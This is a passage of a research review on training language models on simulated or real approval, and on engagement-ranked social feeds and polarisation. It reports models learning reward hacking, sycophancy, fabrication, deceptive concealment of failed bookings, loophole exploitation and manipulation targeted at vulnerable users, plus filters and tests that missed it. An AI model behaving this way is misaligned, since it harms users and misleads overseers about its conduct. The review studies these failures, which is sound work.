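The feed-ranking agents in the simulations so far could only choose among existing posts. A language model writes its own posts, so when it learns from approval it can also change what the posts claim. Training a model this way on a real community would mean publishing whatever it wrote while learning, so most researchers have used a simulated audience, in which other language models play readers, customers or users and their choices supply the reward.

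### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and news posts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, short campaign speeches from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to write posts that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

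The model wrote two versions for every training item. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters. For each character, it read both versions, wrote down the character's thoughts and chose the version the character preferred.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the version that most characters preferred, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and throws the other away. The model then learns to imitate the winners. If a is the item and m* the winning text, training minimises

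loss_RFT = −log π(m* | a)

where π(m* | a) is the probability that the model would write m* when given a. Their second method, text feedback, adds another task. The model also learns to predict what each character wrote about the two versions:

loss_TFB = loss_RFT − λ × (sum over the 20 characters of log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂))

Here tᵢ is the i-th character's comment, m₁ and m₂ are the two versions, and λ is the weight given to the comments, which was 1 in the experiments. A comment may show which sentence made a pitch win, information that the vote alone doesn't provide.

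Both methods made the models slightly more popular with the simulated audience. After text feedback, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's posts, and Llama's won 52.4%. In sales, Llama won 55.9% and Qwen 50.5%. The 7.5% engagement boost reported in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between Qwen's social media win rate and an even split, not a 7.5% increase in likes.

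### How much harmful content the training added

El and Zou used GPT-4o to check the test outputs for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of outputs flagged, with the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Content flagged | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
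|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |
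| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |

The largest relative increase, 188.6%, was from about 17 to about 49 posts out of 1,024. Llama's rate fell after the same training, but the trained Llama still produced more of these posts than the trained Qwen.

"Disinformation" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. GPT-4o judged whether an output contained numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the source. In the paper's example, a post about a bombing in Quetta gives the death toll as 80, when the article reported at least 78. Many such errors would make a feed worse, but they are very different from invented stories. The check for populism looks for phrases like "take back" and "fight for the people", which many human candidates also use. People who reviewed 20 examples of each kind mostly agreed with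 GPT-4o, except on unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten posts they considered harmful.

Some of the pairings in the abstract are misleading. It pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama after text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model.

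When the figures are matched correctly, the trade-off between approval and honesty is less consistent. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales by 57%, although its pitches won only 50.08% of comparisons. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained fewer unsupported numbers. Fine-tuning itself may therefore cause some of the harm, whatever the audience prefers. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen versions would help separate the two effects, but El and Zou did not report one. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) gives some reason to want this control. Fine-tuning on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lowered models' scores on a truthfulness test, and so did fine-tuning on Reddit posts, although neither rewarded approval. The comparison is loose because those models learned from text written by others, while El and Zou's models learned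 from their own output.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

The second experiment also shows how noisy the headline figure is. Qwen's disinformation rate after text feedback was again 4.79%, but the reported increase was only 77.4% because the untrained Qwen scored 2.70%, up from 1.66% in the first experiment. The untrained Llama scored 5.86%, down from 7.78%. Neither untrained model had learned from any audience, so these differences are presumably due to chance, and they are large enough to explain most of Llama's apparent improvement. Qwen's increase of two or three percentage points after text feedback looks real.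 After rejection fine-tuning, its rate rose with the first audience and fell slightly with the second.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

An earlier experiment, which used private conversations rather than public posts, found much more severe behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and put it in four settings.

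| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit the user wanted to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
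| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

In each round, the model held thousands of conversations, and another language model played the user and rated its replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, the user was a pharmacist with a gambling habit who was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised keeping the inventory straight so that nobody would notice.

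The risky-choice setting comes closest to the incentive in the 30-post example. A simulated user who took the risk had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model gained by changing what the user did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this good outcome is unrealistic, as is a booking tool that always fails. They call the general behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes in people. Most of their users already wanted what the model encouraged.

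None of this required planning far ahead, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Shortening the agent's horizon would therefore not have prevented it. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

It is implausible that everyone who talks to a chatbot about their gambling would reward it for encouraging them, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot might keep from previous conversations, and the profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

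Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to give the rest appropriate advice. This policy earns the highest possible reward because the other users would rate harmful advice lower.

The model also learned to target gameable users when their profiles didn't include the word "gullible". In one version, half the users were gameable, and the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to behave harmfully towards users who liked red. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer from the conversation which users were gameable. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

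### Why safety training and filtering fell short

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which would have given a developer more reason to trust a model that was still harmful.

Filtering worked better in some settings. GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. However, the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this subtler tactic, although Williams and colleagues had explicitly told it that hiding errors from the user was deceptive.

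In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Training often had no effect on scores in the two sycophancy tests and one toxic-language test that Williams and colleagues used. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. This is unsurprising, since a general test is not designed to include the particular cues that set off the behaviour. The researchers found that language models could recognise the more blatant cases when given conversations like those used in training, but normally only the company doing the training would have these.

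When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the profile. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced a reply, so this is weak evidence of intent, but it suggests that an auditor couldn't rely on the reasoning to reveal the problem.

The same kinds of harm appeared in three sizes of Gemma-2, Google's open model, up to 27 billion parameters.

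### Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, five months after Williams and colleagues published their results, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update became known for excessive flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

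The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. The company published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so it is unclear how much they mattered. Its explanation is still credible, partly because the admission goes against its own interest.

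The checks before release failed much as the tests had in the simulated study. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. User approval had therefore influenced both the training and the release decision, so a model that was good at winning approval would tend to pass. OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before releases and would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good.

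Meta has optimised chatbots for engagement more deliberately. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 generations of models for the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions tested after launch increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The reward came mostly from trained annotators, who compared replies for how engaging they were, because the researchers found user behaviour too noisy. Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only helped to select training examples. The annotators provide a check that raw ratings lack, but they were also judging engagement. The trials were also too short to show whether people became dependent on a character.

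### Views, penalties and loopholes

Online platforms also have rules, and a model rewarded for engagement may learn to get around them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems for areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 were real regulations with later amendments removed, 20 contained planted loopholes, and 20 set the same loopholes in fictional worlds.

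The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and a list of what earned or lost points, then wrote a plan in ordinary English. Gemini 3 Flash translated the plan into actions, worked out their consequences from a fixed description that Qwen never saw, and added up the points. Training favoured plans that scored well, but nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the software added a rule to close it, so the model had to find another. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets combined so many tricks that it matched nine of the ten amendments in that system.

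Across the 32 real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that authorities had later closed, though it may already have read about many of them. When Liu and colleagues asked the untrained model for the same number of plans, it found 53.75%, so training added 7.5 percentage points. On the fictional systems, the untrained model did better, with 60.60% against 52.10%. However, a model trained on the real regulations beat one trained on the fictional systems by more than 15 points, which suggests that it had learned something general about finding loopholes.

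In the social media system, a plan earned one point per 1,000 views and 20 points for content that reached its audience. It lost 10 points if the platform removed the content and 100 if it suspended the account, so an extra 100,000 views would offset a suspension. The trained model's best score was about 25 times the 720 points that repeated prompting achieved without training. However, these scores come from a game in which the simulator calculated the views and no reader, real or simulated, reacted to a post.

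When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties across the real regulations by as much as 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. Lowering the randomness of its plans helped a little, cutting the share of loopholes found in three systems from 70% to 57%. When the researchers asked the model to criticise its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes. Models often refused when asked outright to find a loophole, but almost never refused when asked to earn a high score.

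After the same training, four newer open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

### Persuading a sceptical juror

The closest later experiment to El and Zou's supports the finding that rewarding persuasion can increase fabrication. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a claim that went beyond the list was easy to identify. Another model played a juror, who heard three arguments and gave a probability of convicting after each. The reward was

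final probability − initial probability + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only encouraged properly laid-out answers.

When the juror began at 10%, training raised Qwen3-8B's average shift from 37 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on. These effects are much larger than El and Zou's, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Wei and colleagues used a more powerful form of reinforcement learning, and their models tried to persuade one listener over several turns.

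Honest methods also worked. Logical argument was associated with larger shifts in belief, as were misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change their mind. The reward did not distinguish between these methods, so the model could use whichever came more easily.

Some of the fabrication may have been error rather than deception. Wei and colleagues extracted false claims and asked the models whether each was true according to the evidence. As training went on, the models got worse at recognising fabrications, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. A model that can't tell its claim is unsupported isn't, strictly speaking, deceiving the juror, but the juror is still misled.

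The best remedy combined telling the model which forms of persuasion were acceptable, fine-tuning it on a few honest examples, and subtracting reward for dishonest methods. Both Qwen models then balanced persuasiveness and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, which did not undergo the training. Teaching a model to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest. The penalties depend on a judge that can recognise dishonesty, which is easier when the evidence is a fixed list than when posts can be about any subject.

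None of these experiments trained a leading 2026 model on an audience's approval. El and Zou trained GPT-4o-mini for sales and social media, but reported only how popular its outputs became. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election data as unsafe, but had no comparable restriction on the sales and social media tasks.

### Are simulated audiences too easy to fool?

El and Zou's audience consists of 20 characters played by one language model, GPT-4o-mini, and is not a sample of the public. The two examples they print are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Several harms shrank or disappeared when they replaced such characters with demographic profiles, so the choice of audience affects the results. El and Zou also accept that a simulated audience may favour text that matches its own style, in which case the trained model would partly be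 learning GPT-4o-mini's style.

A more serious problem is that the simulated readers could not check the facts, because they saw two pitches and not the original product description. When a trained model invented the detail that a watch case was made of silicone, no customer could discover otherwise and return the watch. In a real community, someone might reply with a correction. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise fabrication, which might reduce it. But people scrolling through a feed don't check most of what they read, and some false claims are very hard to check.

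El and Zou reply mainly with a test in which people compared pitches from the untrained Llama with pitches from Llama after text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from the simulated audience. The 925 choices came from only 38 people judging 49 pairs, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests.

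El and Zou also ran this test only for sales pitches, not for campaign speeches or social media posts. It shows that training a model to please simulated customers can make its pitches more appealing to real ones, but not that people fell for false claims. GPT-4o had flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches for misrepresentation, so probably only one or two of the 49 pitches in the test contained any. Most of the extra appeal must have come from something other than misrepresentation.

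They also argue that AI assistants may increasingly shop on people's behalf, which would make a simulated customer realistic. This is a reasonable defence of the sales experiment, but it is less relevant to communities whose members are people.

Williams and colleagues defend their simulated users by claiming only that some people, not most, would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Their experiment suggests that 2% of users is enough for a chatbot to learn this behaviour. The argument is strong for private chat, because real people may reward agreement, fail to see harm that comes later, or not know that the chatbot has hidden an error from them. The GPT-4o episode adds some evidence that feedback from real users can push a model in the same direction, though towards milder behaviour than in the simulations.

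The argument doesn't transfer easily to public posts, because everyone sees the same text. Suppose a manipulative message raises the ratings of 2 readers in 100 by five points each and lowers the ratings of the other 98 by one point each. In private chats, a model can send the message only to those two readers and gain ten points. The same message in a public post would lose 88 points overall. But this deters manipulation only if disapproval counts against the post. If the reward counts angry replies as engagement, replies from the other 98 readers may increase it. A personalised feed could also show the post mainly to people who respond well to it, much as a private chat would.

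Models can also be trained on real votes from a public audience instead of simulated ones. Walter learned from old Bluesky posts, and *KARMA* (2026) describes a reward model trained on engagement with Reddit conversations. Models trained with that reward became better at recognising humour and classifying sentiment, so the votes evidently contained some useful information about how people talk. A variant exposed directly to Reddit's inflammatory content could become worse behaved, and the paper presents learning through a reward model as safer. The tests measured what models understand about conversation, not how a community would respond to their posts.

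Only El and Zou's simulated audience resembles the readers of a post, and even its 20 characters judged each message separately, without being able to see one another's likes, reply to one another or share anything. So the experiment can't show whether approval from a few early readers would have made a false post more convincing to the rest.

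## Amplification and polarisation in engagement-ranked feeds

On a real platform, people who write posts see how readers react, so ranking software that favours hostile posts may change what people write, as well as what they read and how they feel about each other. Researchers have tested parts of this on Facebook, Instagram, X and Bluesky, with results that at first seem to conflict.

### Amplification compared with what?

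This formula measures amplification by a type of post's share of the feed, with the alternative ranking as the baseline:

amplification = (share under the ranking ÷ share under the baseline) − 1

A claim that a platform amplifies hostile posts means little without a stated comparison. Suppose hostile posts make up 12% of someone's feed. If they would make up 8% of a chronological feed of the accounts that person follows, the platform amplifies them by 50% relative to that feed. If they would make up 4% of a feed the person had picked by hand, the amplification relative to that feed is 200%. But if they make up 15% of a random sample of everything on the platform, the platform reduces them by 20% relative to that sample.

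Most researchers use a chronological feed as the baseline because platforms used to work that way and some still offer one. But a chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so it is not neutral. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that X would show the same users in chronological and ranked feeds. News outlets supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the ranked ones. One could say that X's ranking demotes news or that chronological order amplifies organisations that publish all day.

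Percentages can also hide a change in the number of hostile posts a person sees. If a more engaging feed keeps someone scrolling through 130 posts instead of 100, and 10% are hostile in both cases, that person sees 13 hostile posts instead of 10.

### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter's ranking with 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They then shuffled the two sets together and asked the user about every tweet.

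The ranked tweets contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings typically vary). They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. After reading them, people felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

People liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but among political tweets they liked the ranked ones less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. So at least for politics, the software was selecting posts that held people's attention but that they liked less.

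Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The result suggests that a feed built on stated preferences could be both calmer and more one-sided, although the pool held only about 20 tweets per person and may have included few civil ones from opponents.

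Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could write the ranking software themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the experiment that Kellogg Insight also covered. William Brady led the eight-week study, which ran around the 2024 US election and was published in *Nature*. His team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed that limited very frequent posters and toxic posts. Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, users of the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-ranked feed did.

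Brady's team wrote the engagement ranker, so these percentages come from an imitation of a commercial feed. They are in the same direction as the results Milli and colleagues measured on Twitter's own ranking.

### How authors learn from the ranking

A ranker that favours outrage can also increase how much outrage people write. Highly ranked posts reach more readers and collect more likes. The people who write them notice and write more like them, and other members come to think that such posts are normal. The ranker then trains on the reactions to this new mix of posts. A ranker that optimises only for the next click can start this loop without user tampering.

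The best evidence that users learn from likes comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, which Brady, Molly Crockett and colleagues published in 2021. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, they used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who got more likes and retweets when they expressed outrage were more likely to express it again later. The team could not tell from the tweets alone whether likes caused the later outrage, because an event that angers everybody would increase both. They therefore also ran experiments on a simulated Twitter, where they found the same pattern.

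People with moderate networks were particularly sensitive to likes and shares on their outraged posts, according to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*. The effect was weaker in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common. A ranking that rewards outrage might therefore change moderate communities most.

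Facebook provides a well-known example of authors adapting to a ranking. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. The same documents included an estimate by one Polish political party's social media team that negative posts had gone from half of its output to 80% because of the change. The team was estimating its own behaviour, and politicians have a reason to blame Facebook for their negativity. But this is still an account of professional authors deliberately producing more of what the ranking rewarded.

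The loop also makes amplification harder to measure. Imagine that 20% of the posts in a community are angry and that the ranking gives each angry post 1.5 times the exposure of any other. If p is the share of posts that are angry, readers see them as this share of their feed:

1.5p / (1.5p + 1 − p)

At first, angry posts fill 27% of the ranked feed, so amplification against an unranked feed is 36%. Now suppose that each month authors shift what they write halfway towards the mix they saw in their feeds. After six months, 47% of all posts are angry, and angry posts fill 57% of the ranked feed. An auditor who compared the two feeds then would measure amplification of only 22%, although the ranking has greatly increased the share of angry posts. The unranked feed has become a poor baseline because the ranking has changed what people write. Milli and colleagues warn of this problem in their study.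 The example exaggerates the effect, since nothing in it stops the rise and real authors have other reasons for writing what they do.

Researchers have yet to observe the whole loop on a real platform. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking led them to overestimate how normal it was to post moralised, emotional political content, and this was linked to stronger intentions to post such content themselves. On Bluesky, however, the engagement-ranked feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared over eight weeks.

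The Bluesky result offers limited reassurance, because the experiment could test whether people copy what they see but could hardly test whether they learn from the reactions they get. Brady's team changed what 2,000 people read, but those people's own posts mostly went to readers outside the experiment, whose feeds had not changed. An angry post would therefore have earned about as many likes as before.

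Sources also conflict on what the Bluesky users learned about their community's standards. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, but Kellogg Insight reports the opposite. Northwestern also says that the direction of the error surprised the researchers. That fits Kellogg Insight's version better, because the obvious prediction was that a feed full of toxic posts would make such posts seem acceptable.

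### Opinions, feelings and contacts

Researchers use "polarisation" for at least three things. Opinion polarisation is the distance between what groups believe. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and often report it as the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other one. Segregation of contacts is the extent to which people follow and talk to only their own side.

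These can move in opposite directions. In this invented community, two equal groups disagree about a tax, and in January the feed begins to show everyone popular posts from the other group:

| Measure | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for the tax in each group (0–10) | 3 and 7, a gap of 4 | 4 and 6, a gap of 2 |
| Warmth towards own group minus warmth towards the other | 70 − 40 = 30 | 75 − 25 = 50 |
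| Follows that stay within a member's own group | 80% | 65% |

Some of the posts contain good arguments, so opinions converge. Members also follow more accounts from the other group, and some do so to argue. But many of the popular posts are insulting, so the groups like each other less. Someone who looked only at follows would miss this dislike and conclude that the feed had brought the community together.

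Real studies can disagree for the same reason. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that attributes conflicting findings about echo chambers to researchers measuring different things, such as what people see, whom they are connected to or what they think.

### Turning the ranking off, and turning it on

The largest test of feed ranking took place during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta moved some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months, with more than 20,000 people in the study on each platform. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes did not measurably change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that related experiments also found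 no effect on polarisation when they removed reshared posts, showed people less content from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements.

Facebook changed its ranking during the study. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that temporary emergency measures after the election reduced the misinformation in people's feeds. For part of the study, the comparison group therefore had a ranked feed with less misinformation than usual. This would affect the polarisation result only if the measures also made the feed less divisive.

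An experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests another reason for the null result. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of turning the ranking both off and on, whereas the Meta study had only turned it off.

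Turning the ranked feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, the same result as on Facebook and Instagram. Turning it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarisation, and turning the ranking on changed a combined measure of the two by only −0.004 SD.

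The asymmetry probably arises because people keep following the accounts they discover. X's ranking showed users more posts from conservatives and from political activists, and some users began to follow conservative activists. The chronological feeds of users who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched to it. People who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts they found through it, so they continue to see much of what it introduced.

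This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study differed from the rest. For instance, they were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control one's own feed.

If everyone moved to the right by the same amount, the parties would be no further apart, so a shift to the right isn't necessarily polarisation. Here Republicans and independents seem to have moved while Democrats hardly did, which would have widened the gap in opinions without changing how much the parties dislike each other. The sample was too small to establish this.

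### Re-ranking hostile posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes hundreds of things at once, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025). Their browser extension intercepted participants' feeds on X, and a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices and partisan violence. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes, which made up about 10.6% of what participants saw.

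In the summer of 2024, the researchers ran two parallel experiments with 1,256 people in total. After three days without changes, the extension re-ranked the treatment groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved the flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other it added flagged posts, which increased exposure by 23%.

People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But opposite treatments produced opposite effects in two separate experiments, which is good evidence that the posts matter. Most participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not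 just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

During the week, people who saw fewer flagged posts also reported being about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale when asked while scrolling, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions in the survey after the experiment. They also found no significant difference in likes, reposts or time on X.

Piccardi and colleagues show that hostile political posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, but not how much of that hostility X's ranking had added. In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that is right, a ranker that optimises for engagement might increase hostility mainly by showing people more political posts of every kind. However, Milli and colleagues found more hostility in the tweets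 that Twitter's ranking selected, which suggests that the ranking favoured hostile posts in particular.

Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments, using a browser extension to alter desktop users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds between September 2024 and February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five rankings. Two rankings favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Of the other three, one added news from reliable sources, one added posts that both parties were likely to value (a form of bridging), and one added posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

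Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, as people became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes, so one result below the usual 5% threshold is weaker evidence than it would be if they had planned only one. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect was individually significant for the ranking that added news and the one that promoted constructive posts while demoting hostile ones.

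With these rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences of social media, mainly in the groups that got extra news or stereotype-breaking posts.

Both teams compare the effects they found with the long-term rise in American affective polarisation. Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5-degree effect with two and a half years of growth, since the gap between the parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year. This comparison makes a small change sound large. Feeds also cannot be the original cause of that growth, which goes back four decades, long before Facebook. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that social media is a primary cause of polarisation. Ceren Budak also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and its findings are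 compatible with this view because a feed can make people slightly more or less hostile without being the main reason they are hostile.

### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in what each experiment changed explain much of the disagreement. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the most hostile political posts and moved feelings by about two degrees. If the effect is proportional, a switch to a chronological feed that removed a fifth of those posts would move feelings by less than half a degree. An effect that small would be hard to detect, and the switch also changes other things that might have the opposite effect. A null result for chronological feeds is therefore consistent with a small effect from targeted re-ranking.

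Some of the outcomes are also easier to change than others. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about the other side immediately after each tweet, when any reaction would be strongest. The Meta studies asked about people's general attitudes, weeks or months into the experiment. Views about a current event seem to be easier to change than feelings about a party, which many Americans have held for most of their lives. This would explain how X's ranking could affect opinions about Ukraine and Trump without affecting affective polarisation. In an online experiment with American liberals and conservatives, Jason Burton and colleagues also found that changing how software selects posts can affect people's beliefs (University of Copenhagen, *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*).

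The length of the experiments only partly explains their different results. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after a week, Gauthier and colleagues found none on affective polarisation after seven weeks, and the Meta studies found none after three months. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so their effect may have faded later. Stray and colleagues' smaller effect is better evidence of a lasting change, because people had months to get used to the new feeds. However, the researchers received only 3,739 responses to their final survey, and they could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

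The effect of removing ranking also depends on whether someone's network has already formed, because a few months without ranking can't undo years of following accounts that the ranking suggested. To measure ranking's long-term effect, researchers would have to study newcomers who had never used a ranked feed. The people who had chosen X's chronological feed only approximated that group.

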